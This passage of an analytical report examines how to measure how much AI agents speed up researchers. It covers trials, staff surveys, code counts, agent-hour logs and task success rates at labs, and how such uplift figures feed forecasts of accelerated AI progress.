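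Six months was almost certainly too short for the extra projects to produce papers. A social scientist who starts a project in March will often have nothing to submit by September, so most of the papers in the trial probably came from projects that were already under way. The 14% increase in projects could lead to more papers later, or the new projects could wait because the researchers have no more time to write them up than before. The interval for papers just includes 14%, so the trial can't rule out that papers had already risen as much as projects.

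Six months is long enough to see whether agents help people finish existing projects, provided that the effect is large. If Claude Code sped up the late stages of a paper by 10%, researchers who used it for six months would finish about 10% more papers. But the free access lasted two months, and only 31% of the treated group paid for the plan afterward. A 10% speedup for two months out of six raises the total by 3.3%, close to the 3.5% in the results. The width of the interval implies that the trial could reliably detect only a rise of about 15%, so it would have missed a useful but moderate speedup.

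Following the participants for another year would give the extra projects time to become papers, but it won't fully solve this problem because the two groups may be using nearly the same tools by then. Among the social scientists in Anthropic's surveys, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% in March to 40% in October. In the control group, 14% of researchers ended up paying for the same plan.

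Comparing early adopters with nonadopters shows what the researchers would have concluded without randomization. In the study's opening survey, described in Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), people who already used coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers over the previous six months than others in the same discipline and career stage, but had not submitted more new papers to journals. During the trial, according to Faisal, the early adopters posted 27% more papers than nonadopters, and their papers scored higher on quality. AI may explain some of these differences, since the early adopters used agents far more than the treated group did. But economists were several times as likely to use agents as education researchers, and researchers at top universities were more likely to use them than those elsewhere. Early adopters and nonadopters probably also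 differ in ways that a survey can't adjust for.

The trial also provides little direct evidence about AI R&D. Quantitative social scientists and AI researchers both write a lot of code to analyze data, but an AI researcher can often test an idea within hours and use the result the same week. Many more projects would therefore be finished during a six-month trial in an AI company.

### How the designs compare

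| Design | What it identifies | Main bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose tasks, and chance decides whether they may use AI (METR's trials) | Time saved on the tasks people are willing to submit | Refusals and withheld tasks make the speedup too low | $50 to $150 per hour of work |
| One fixed task, with the model assigned at random (METR's pilot) | How much faster people reach a given result with one model than with another | The task may be unusually suitable for the newer model | Up to eight hours of skilled work per participant |
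| Fixed tasks with an estimated time for working without AI (the forum post) | Speedup over working without AI, if the estimates are right | Errors in the estimates, in either direction | About $10,000 per model for 50 one-hour tasks, perhaps ten times more with experts |
| Access offered to people at random (Anthropic's trial) | Effect of an offer on months of real output | The control group also uses AI, so the effect looks too small | About $80,000 worth of accounts, plus payments and a six-month wait |
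| A sudden loss of access (Hua's study) | Effect of one model rather than another on public work | Merge rates hardly respond to time saved | Little money, but nobody can schedule it |

The table leaves out the work that people don't get done because they have to go without AI. Someone with an uplift of *u* who spends *h* hours without AI loses *h*(1 − 1/*u*) hours' worth of their usual output. For a 40-hour week, this is about 27 hours if the uplift is 3 and about 7 hours if it is 1.2. But in the earlier example, detecting an uplift of 3 took about four people without AI, for a total loss of about 107 hours, while detecting an uplift of 1.2 took 118 people, for a total loss of about 787 hours. A company whose researchers are three times as productive with AI could therefore confirm this with little lost output overall, but it would have to persuade a few of them to give up two thirds of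 a week's output.

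## Surveys, code counts and agent hours

Few companies will ask their researchers to give up that much output, so companies mostly publish figures that are easy to collect. They survey their staff, count the code in their repositories and analyze agent logs.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic has polled its employees about several successive models. METR notes that the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents each, and that a later Slack poll about Claude Mythos Preview had 130. With 18 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from the fifth-lowest answer to the fifth-highest. That range covers more than half of the answers, compared with less than a fifth when there are 130.

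Anthropic also relied on a staff survey when it argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the framing was poor and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

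The Mythos Preview poll produced a much larger number. In March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, criticizes Anthropic for publishing neither the question nor what it meant by productivity. An employee who answers "four" might mean that last week's tasks would have taken four weeks without AI, that Anthropic would need four times as many people to replace the AI, or that AI helps as much as if everyone could work four hours in every hour. The last claim is by far the strongest, because it covers meetings and thinking as well as coding. If it were true, the post's author would expect fully automated AI research years sooner. The author's own guess, made with low confidence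 and without inside data, is about 1.55.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* added that the poll asked about output on the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. This should exclude projects that people took on only because AI had made them easy, if respondents kept the condition in mind. Anthropic expects the true uplift in March was somewhat below four, but finds it plausible that many of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

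METR's May survey, which asked about speed and value separately, drew answers from 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways:

- how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI;
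- how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need as a replacement;
- what fraction of the value would have remained without AI.

The medians for these questions ranged from 1.4 to 2. Answers to the first and third should match, since someone who needs two months without AI to do one month's AI-assisted work would deliver half the value in a month without AI. They did not match, so even careful respondents find these questions hard.

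An example from METR shows how much a single "Cadillac task" can inflate reported speed. A researcher spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI does not help with the rest of the week's work. Without AI, the same work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the researcher can truthfully report a speedup of 3.9, even if the website is worth almost nothing to the project. METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value in its survey was not larger.

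The value figures could still be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and they may be unusually interested in AI. METR examined seven people who claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two value questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly the developers in METR's first trial had misjudged their own speed. But they might also have overcorrected, or AI might help less with the work they do.

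Some surveys measure the value of AI tools by asking what people would give up for them. METR's median respondent would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers, not employees, get most of the benefit. OpenAI posed a hypothetical trade to its own teams, and the median of 101 respondents would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If six people with agents are worth ten without, each counts as 1.67 people. This implies a researcher uplift of less than 1.67-fold, because ten people rarely get 1.67 times as much done as six.

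METR's value figures, Redwood's guess and OpenAI's trade all fall between 1.4 and 2. They come from different months and populations, so their agreement may be partly coincidence. Still, it suggests that Anthropic's respondents were thinking of speed, or of the parts of their job where AI helps most.

### Counting merged code

Code counts don't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic counts the lines of code its engineers merge into its code base. The number per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude could run code itself, and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

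The timing strongly suggests that AI caused most of the increase. But Anthropic warns that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It also says it does not reward people for the number of lines they write, so they have one less reason to pad their code.

The simplest distortion is extra length. A language model may write 80 lines where an experienced engineer would write 50, for example by repeating a function instead of reusing it. If Claude's code is 1.6 times as long as necessary and makes up 80% of the total, the eightfold increase corresponds to 8 × (0.2 + 0.8/1.6) = 5.6 times as much working code. Longer code can also slow down the people and agents who maintain it.

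Work that people do only because AI makes it easy causes a distortion that is harder to correct. Redwood Research argued in October 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI lets them generate a lot of code with very little value. Some of this extra work is still useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the estimate greatly overstates the gain, but Anthropic did get a more reliable service.

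A code count can also miss benefits, such as an experiment that an agent analyzed without changing any code, the removal of a thousand unnecessary lines, or a bug that an agent found before it reached users. Anthropic estimates that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

### Agent hours, experiments and calls for help

OpenAI published a wider set of activity measures in September. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the figure to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day and notes that it includes agents that other agents started.

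Agent hours measure input rather than output. If a researcher gives the same problem to four agents and uses one answer, the hours of all four count. An agent that runs all night without making progress adds more hours than one that solves the problem in ten minutes. A model that works twice as fast would halve the total without reducing the output.

By October, the average had grown to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, and more than two thirds of researchers had average daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Median usage at OpenAI's list prices rose faster, from a little over $600 per researcher per day in mid-August to $2,400 in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reasons for such increases include more expensive models and changes in how agents behave, as well as more activity. Spending roughly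 quadrupled while running time less than doubled, so spending is clearly a poor guide to how much more work agents are doing.

Experiment counts are closer to research output. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, and the increase went along with heavier use of Codex. OpenAI cautions that its compute also grew a great deal over this period. A researcher with twice as many GPU hours could run twice as many experiments without any help from AI. Agents may also make people less selective about which experiments they run, since a badly planned one now takes less effort to run. But an agent can also lower the count while speeding up the research, because checking an idea thoroughly on a small model can make several large experiments unnecessary.

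One of OpenAI's measures is how often researchers ask other people for technical help, which falls as AI helps more. Researchers post fewer requests in a main internal support channel, and fewer come to the office hours where specialists help with broken experiments. One team has stopped holding these sessions. OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed support channel where requests have risen to make up for the drop. More reliable infrastructure could also have reduced the number of questions. But if agents are the cause, each question they answer saves time for both the researcher and the specialist, and neither a code count nor an agent-hour total would include the time the specialist saves.

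OpenAI does not treat any of this as a measurement of overall progress. It expects researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects those tasks to become the bottleneck, with compute as another limit. High-level planning still made up a minimal share of the text its agents produced.

### Grading the task logs

Whether agents succeed at the work people give them is the best of the easy-to-collect measures. OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finish a task without human intervention.

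| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent as a grader to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Nobody timed people on these tasks. The grader also looked for evidence of how each task turned out and classified the outcome as a success, a failure or uncertain. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by estimated length and calculated the success rate in each group. It updated the method for the November comparison.

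Errors in estimated task length can change the measured success rate even if the grader judges every outcome correctly. Suppose agents succeed on 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of three-hour tasks. If a third of the tasks that the grader puts in the two-to-four-hour group really take one hour, the group's success rate is 43% instead of 30%. Underestimating task lengths has the opposite effect. A company can check for these errors by timing people on a small random sample of tasks.

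Judging success is also difficult. Passing an automated test is weak evidence that code is good enough to use. In a March 2026 study summarized in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the agent-written changes that passed a well-known programming benchmark's tests. The researcher's reaction is often better evidence, but many people close a session without comment, whether they are satisfied or have given up.

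In September, OpenAI left such uncertain cases out. Suppose a grader finds 30 clear successes, 30 clear failures and 40 uncertain cases among 100 tasks. Leaving out the uncertain cases gives a success rate of 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Anthropic uses a stricter rule for its own Claude Code sessions. Its grader, also a Claude model, counts a session as successful only if the agent clearly succeeded and needed no corrections. On the same 100 tasks, that rule would give 30%. Anthropic's success rate on its most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. That figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%, because the rules, tasks and graders all differ.

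A consistent rule still produces a misleading trend if the share of uncertain cases changes. If ten of the failures in the example became uncertain because researchers stopped telling the agent when it was wrong, the success rate would rise from 50% to 60% with no change in the agent's work.

People's choice of tasks could matter even more. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. For example, they might have given agents 100 three-hour tasks in March, of which the agents completed 23. If the researchers then learned to recognize 50 tasks that agents would fail and did those themselves, the agents would complete 23 of the remaining 50, or 46%. This would reproduce the whole increase in the table's first row without any improvement in the model. Researchers would still waste less time on hopeless attempts.

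Selection is unlikely to explain all of the actual trend. OpenAI observed in September that researchers were delegating more long and high-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate if tasks within each group also got harder. The models released between March and October also did much better on tests with fixed tasks. But the logs alone don't show how much of the doubling came from each cause.

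Success also varied widely by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. For a three-hour task that takes half an hour to brief and check, the formula for unreliable agents in the section on research benchmarks gives a task speedup of 2.65 at a 79% success rate and 1.09 at 25%. The speedup of 2.65 is probably too high for monitoring, because overlooking a problem can waste days of compute.

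Like most benchmarks, a count of the tasks that agents complete without human intervention leaves out much of the help that people get from agents. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in OpenAI's September analysis involved at least one human intervention.

Anthropic also measures how much of its work Claude leads. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader assigned a level on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Claude leads a task if it does most of the task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, compared with less than 1% in February,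 but fully automated none of it.

An index with a threshold can jump even when the underlying change is gradual. More than 90% of the work had already reached at least the level just below the threshold, where people and AI collaborate. If many tasks were close to the threshold in February, a modest improvement would have pushed them over it at once. The index also doesn't measure speed. A person who closely supervises Claude for three hours on a task that used to take three hours has saved no time, even though Claude led the work.

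Anthropic has also used logs to test judgment. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, gave models the session up to that point, and asked for the next step. A Claude grader, given the session's outcome, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's actual next step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. The figures allow a comparison between the two models, but Anthropic acknowledges that they don't show Claude has better judgment than researchers, because the test used only moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

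### Transcripts as an upper bound

Agent logs can also provide an estimate of time saved. In one of METR's *Notes*, Amy Deng of METR analyzed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its technical staff in February 2026 to see whether such estimates could replace an experiment. A transcript records what the person asked for and what the agent delivered, so one can estimate how long the person would have needed to do the same work by hand and compare that with the time they spent on the session.

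Deng treats the result as an upper bound on the productivity gain because, as with Epoch AI's estimate from code, people would have done less work, or different work, without AI. The transcripts leave out meetings, reading and thinking. If AI helps less with these, a speedup calculated only from agent sessions will be higher than the speedup of the whole job. They may also omit time the person spent fixing the agent's code afterward. And if the estimated time by hand is too low, the result may not be an upper bound. Still, if the bound came out at 1.3, a claim of fourfold uplift for the same people would be hard to defend.

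### What companies could check with their own records

Companies already hold the data to test most of these distortions. Outsiders usually see only the totals.

| Distortion | Measures affected | A check with existing records |
|---|---|---|
| Longer code for the same function | Merged lines | Have the agent rewrite a sample of old human-written changes and compare the lengths |
| Work done only because it became cheap | Merged lines, reported speed, transcript estimates | See how many tasks were in plans or backlogs before agents could do them, and have managers rate the value of a random sample |
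| Changed task mix | Success rates | Run the newer agent on the tasks that people delegated in March |
| More compute | Experiment counts | Compare researchers whose GPU hours stayed about the same |
| Uncertain outcomes | Success rates | Ask the researchers who assigned a sample of those tasks what happened |
| Different staff | Any average per person | Follow the same people over time, as Hua did with developers |

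Rerunning the March tasks would be the most valuable of these checks for OpenAI's headline figure. The company would need to restore its code as it was when the researcher made each request, make sure the newer model had not seen the eventual solution in training, and use the same grader for both agents. The difference in success rates would then come from the agents, because the tasks would be identical.

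Checking value takes more judgment. A backlog helps identify work people already wanted done, but it may include items nobody considered important and will miss some of the best new projects. METR recommends surveying managers or people who study productivity, who are used to deciding whether spending on AI tools is worthwhile. Managers could rate samples of finished work from before and after agents became common without being told which period each came from, though the style of the code might reveal it.

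METR suggests attaching real consequences to survey answers. A company could ask employees how much money they would accept to lose AI for a month, then pay some of them, chosen at random, and take away their AI. An employee who overstated the amount would risk missing a payment they would have been glad to take. METR would also ask employers how much they would accept, since employers receive most of the value of the work.

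## From code to research output to forecasts

A company that made all these corrections would know how much more useful code its researchers write. To estimate how much faster AI progress becomes, it would still have to convert the gain in code into researcher uplift, and researcher uplift into progress. Each conversion requires an assumption about how far more of one input, such as code, can make up for a shortage of another, such as good ideas.

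### Amdahl's law

The simplest conversion is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the speedup of the whole job is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding, and AI makes coding eight times as fast. A week's work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625 weeks, a speedup of 1.78. Even if coding took no time, the speedup would be only 2, because the other half of the work would take as long as before.

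Amdahl's law assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work. Someone who gets through that mix 1.78 times as fast also writes 1.78 times as much code, and could never write more than twice as much. But Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code. Either much of the new code is unnecessary, or researchers now use far more code for each result than before.

### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

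Kwa assumes at first that none of it is padding and asks how much more research eight times as much code would produce. This requires a *production function*, a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs. The most common type is the Cobb-Douglas function, which multiplies the inputs after raising each to a power:

research output = code<sup>*β*</sup> × other work<sup>1−*β*</sup>

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output rises by a factor of *M* and the amount of other work stays the same, researcher uplift is *M*<sup>*β*</sup>. With *M* = 8 and *β* = 0.5, it is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

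METR's example of documents and pull requests in the first section used the same function, and its three measures of uplift fell in the same order as they do here. AI speeds up the old mix of work by a factor of 1.78 and raises the value produced by a factor of 2.83. The new mix would have taken 4.5 times as long without AI.

Cobb-Douglas is only one possibility. The *elasticity of substitution*, *σ*, describes how readily one input can replace another. At *σ* = 0, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs a frame and two wheels. Cobb-Douglas corresponds to *σ* = 1, and at higher values extra code can largely replace other work. If coding becomes *g* times as fast and researchers divide their time in the best way, then for any *σ* other than 1

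uplift = [*β* *g*<sup>*σ*−1</sup> + (1 − *β*)]<sup>1/(*σ*−1)</sup>

code output *M* = *g*<sup>*σ*</sup> / uplift<sup>*σ*−1</sup>

When *σ* = 0, the first formula is Amdahl's law. Nobody outside Anthropic knows *g* or *σ*, but Kwa calculated for each *σ* the value of *g* that would produce eight times the code.

| *σ* | Speedup of coding (*g*) | Share of time spent coding with AI | Researcher uplift |
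|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes because two effects cancel out. When code is a poor substitute for other work, extra code is worth little, but researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free most of their coding time for other things. Extra code is worth a lot when it is a good substitute, but then a modest speedup would explain the eightfold increase. Kwa thinks *σ* is at least 0.5, since lower values would mean that Anthropic's staff now spend less than 17% of their time coding. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how its researchers divide their time.

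The cancellation is a coincidence that works best when *M* is close to *e*², or about 7.4. If code output rose to 30 times its old level, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.5 with *σ* = 0.5 and 8.5 with *σ* = 2. Kwa's method will therefore become less informative if code output keeps growing. Its estimate also depends heavily on *β*, the coding share, which Kwa set at one half because people he asked found that reasonable. A share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and 70% would give 4.3.

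### Objections to the estimate

The most obvious objection is that AI writes longer code for the same job. In METR's first trial with software developers, ten people completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was about 1.83 times as long when they could use AI (interval 1.22 to 2.57). Kwa calls this estimate sketchy because the interval is wide and the AI tools dated from early 2025. Adjusting for the extra length reduces the increase in code from 8 times to 4.4 times, and the uplift falls to 2.1.

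AI probably also helps more with low-stakes code, such as a quick plot, than with code that controls a large training run. Kwa modeled this by assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If the two kinds used to take equal time, AI would have to speed up low-stakes coding by a factor of 22.6 and high-stakes coding by a factor of 2.8 to produce the observed increase. This model gives an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66, or 1.84 to 2.08 after the length correction.

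Kwa doubts that longer code explains more than a factor of about two. Code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters. AI already wrote most of the code by the end of 2025, so the later increase can't come mainly from replacing concise human code with wordier AI code. This is a good argument, although Kwa concedes that code may also grow longer when researchers become too busy to read it.

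Code that does something new but hardly matters is a more serious problem. Kwa infers the value of code from how much of it people choose to write. That doesn't work if they write it because working with agents is fun, or because adding a feature is easier than deciding which experiment to run next. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long and about half of it nearly worthless. Adjusting for both would leave roughly 2.5 times as much useful code, and an uplift of 1.6.

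Other errors make the estimate too low. The calculation assumes that AI gives no help outside coding. If AI makes the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the uncorrected estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.2. For a coding share of one half, the plausible range for spring 2026 is therefore about 1.6 to 3.2, and most of that range comes from uncertainty about the code's value.

### From researchers to progress

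The next step uses the formula from the plotting example in the first section. Ryan Greenblatt proposed it in the Redwood Research post about Anthropic's productivity poll:

pace of algorithmic progress = labor<sup>0.55</sup> × experiment compute<sup>0.45</sup>

This is another Cobb-Douglas function. Its exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. With compute unchanged, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 makes progress 1.77 times as fast, and an uplift of 3.5 would double the pace.

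The 3.5 is too low for Anthropic's safety threshold, although Kwa compares it with that threshold. The threshold concerns all AI progress, including the part that comes from larger training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of progress to algorithms and one third to training compute:

progress acceleration = 2/3 × (pace of algorithmic progress) + 1/3

Doubling the total rate of progress therefore requires algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, which takes an uplift of 5.3. Kwa's uplift of 2.83 gives a progress acceleration of only 1.5. With an even split, as in Anthropic's ninefold illustration, doubling the total rate takes an uplift of 7.4.

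Greenblatt chose the exponents by judgment and did not fit them to data. He trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold, and he considers 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible in either order. The table shows what three measured uplifts would mean under each alternative, assuming that compute stays on its old trend and that two thirds of progress comes from algorithms.

| Researcher uplift | Progress acceleration, labor<sup>0.7</sup> × compute<sup>0.3</sup> | Progress acceleration, labor<sup>0.3</sup> × compute<sup>0.7</sup> |
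|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.22 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 1.77 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 3.67 | 1.66 |

A threefold uplift with the first pair of exponents speeds up progress more than a tenfold uplift with the second. Measuring uplift precisely is therefore of limited use for judging the current pace until someone estimates the exponents more precisely. Doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 3.7 with the first pair and 21 with the second. Greenblatt understands that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require about 8. Anthropic put the requirement at roughly ten times the uplift it observed in spring 2026. If it was referring to the fourfold gain in its staff poll, the required uplift is about 40, which would imply a labor exponent of only 0.25.

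Compute could also limit progress more strictly than any Cobb-Douglas function allows. If the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute were 0.5, the pace of algorithmic progress would be multiplied by 1 / (0.45 + 0.55/uplift), which has the same form as Amdahl's law. Even infinitely fast researchers would make algorithms improve only 2.2 times as fast, and overall progress could never double without more compute. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calls this kind of bottleneck the best objection to forecasts of runaway progress, but argues that labor can probably replace compute more easily in AI research than economists' estimates for other industries suggest. For instance, a researcher with more time could choose experiments more carefully or run them on smaller models.

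In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine an AI company with as much compute as today's companies but fewer researchers and much less time to think. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make far less algorithmic progress than today's companies should expect a company with a huge number of fast automated researchers to make far more.

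The argument works for Cobb-Douglas. With a labor exponent of 0.55, researchers who are ten times slower make 28% as much progress, and researchers who are ten times faster make 3.5 times as much. But with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the slower researchers would make 17% as much progress, and the faster ones slightly less than twice as much. So even if slow researchers would be a disaster, the benefit of fast ones could still be capped at a low level.

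### Working backwards from doubled progress

Cotra ran the calculation in reverse in November 2026, after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Cotra's steps are:

1. Overall progress is about twice as fast. Because training compute contributes part of it, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, since the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
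2. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, the labor exponent is 0.5, so researcher uplift is the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace takes more labor than reaching it did, so the uplift now may be about 10.

The first step agrees with the formulas above, which give 2.5 if algorithms contribute two thirds of progress and 3 if they contribute half. However, squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration from 1.3 to 3. If algorithms contribute two thirds of progress, an acceleration of 1.3 implies an uplift of 2.1 and an acceleration of 3 implies an uplift of 16, before the third step.

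The second step depends on the labor exponent. With Greenblatt's 0.55, the range would be 3.5 to 7.4 instead of 4 to 9, and with 0.3 it would be 10 to 39. The step also assumes that experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend, which Tadepalli doubts. If compute had risen above its trend by the same factor as labor, an uplift of 2 to 3 would have been enough.

The third step needs a model of how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that research input, meaning labor and compute combined, used to double every year, and that this was just enough to keep progress steady. Algorithms then advance at twice the old pace for six months. This puts them six months ahead of schedule, so each further improvement is as hard as it would otherwise have been six months later. Maintaining the doubled pace now takes another factor of √2 in research input, on top of the original doubling. With an exponent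 of 0.5, the uplift needed rises from 4 to 8 in six months, and to 16 after a year.

If research input had grown only 1.6-fold a year, about the rate Kwa attributes to growing compute alone, the uplift after six months would be 6.4. Cotra's figure of 10 is reasonable for several months of doubled progress, but a forecaster could also defend 5 or 20.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which is surprisingly close to 10. This is weak support for the figure of 10, because the staff's earlier answers were probably too high. The support would be stronger if Anthropic had checked those answers against an experiment.

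### How forecasts use the number

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* tracks AI's effect on research with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI produces as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. The multiplier grows as AI systems take over more of the research, so readers can compare it with real measurements to see whether events are ahead of or behind the scenario.

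In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for the same group. They combined METR's twofold acceleration with its guess that AI caused about 80% of it, and concluded that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. By this estimate, the real world is five months ahead of the scenario.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' later model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Either these forecasters had badly underestimated uplift or METR's estimate is too high. Lifland and colleagues could not determine what was wrong with their model.

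The forecasters kept the model but discarded every simulated future that did not match the 1.7. In the rest, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The most bullish forecaster had previously given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. All of them now expect it in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and the largest single reason for the change was one measurement of acceleration.

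A pilot survey from 2025 relied on test results instead. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting events in general. The survey measured progress in *effective compute*, which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of its algorithms. A model trained with twice the compute and twice the efficiency has four times the effective compute. The main question was whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration.

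The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. If AI did better than people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%. Scores above human level on RE-Bench would have changed the forecasts little, partly because many participants already expected them. The participants were not asked about uplift, so they had to judge how a test result would translate into faster research. By Greenblatt's formula, a threefold acceleration from labor alone requires an uplift of about 12, and sustaining it for two years requires more. The medians are only a rough guide because there were 18 participants, and some seem to have understood the terms differently.

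Other forecasts assume that AI has already automated the research. Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, examined a feedback loop in which better AI software speeds up work on the next version. It estimates about a 60% chance that the loop would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year through software improvements alone, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in one year.

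### Why the trend can matter more than the level

Most of these forecasts depend on when uplift will reach some high value, and therefore on how fast it is growing. If uplift is now *U* and doubles every *d* months, the wait until it reaches a threshold *T* is

*d* × log<sub>2</sub>(*T*/*U*)

Overestimating *U* by a constant factor shortens the predicted wait by a fixed number of months. An error in *d* changes the wait proportionally, so the forecast is off by more months when the threshold is farther away.

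The estimates for 2026 show how easily *d* can be wrong. Lifland and colleagues also tried adding an assumption that AI had made progress 1.2 times as fast in May. By Greenblatt's formulas, 1.2 corresponds to an uplift of 1.6, and the 1.7 in November corresponds to 3.7. Leaving diminishing returns aside, uplift would have doubled about every five months. If human researchers became unnecessary at an uplift of 30, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would happen 15 months after November at that rate.

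If the true acceleration in May was 1.3 instead of 1.2, the uplift then was about 2.0, the doubling time becomes 6.6 months, and the wait becomes 20 months. An error of about a fifth in one early measurement therefore moves the forecast by five months. If both uplift figures were too high by the same proportion, the doubling time would stay the same and the wait would grow by only a month and a half.

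One of Lifland and colleagues' extrapolations, based on how much uplift rises with each point on an index of AI capabilities, is sensitive in the same way. It predicts a superhuman AI researcher in December 2027 if staff reports of past uplift are accurate, but in July 2027 if AI contributed almost nothing a year ago and all of the speedup is recent. The second date is earlier because uplift that started lower must have grown more steeply since then.

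The trend also matters because of diminishing returns. A one-time jump in uplift speeds up progress at first, but the effect fades as ideas become harder to find, and only continued growth in research effort sustains the faster pace. Accordingly, Forethought's *Speed-up calculator*, which estimates the effect of automation without a runaway feedback loop, includes faster growth in the number and quality of researchers as one of the two factors behind the speedup.

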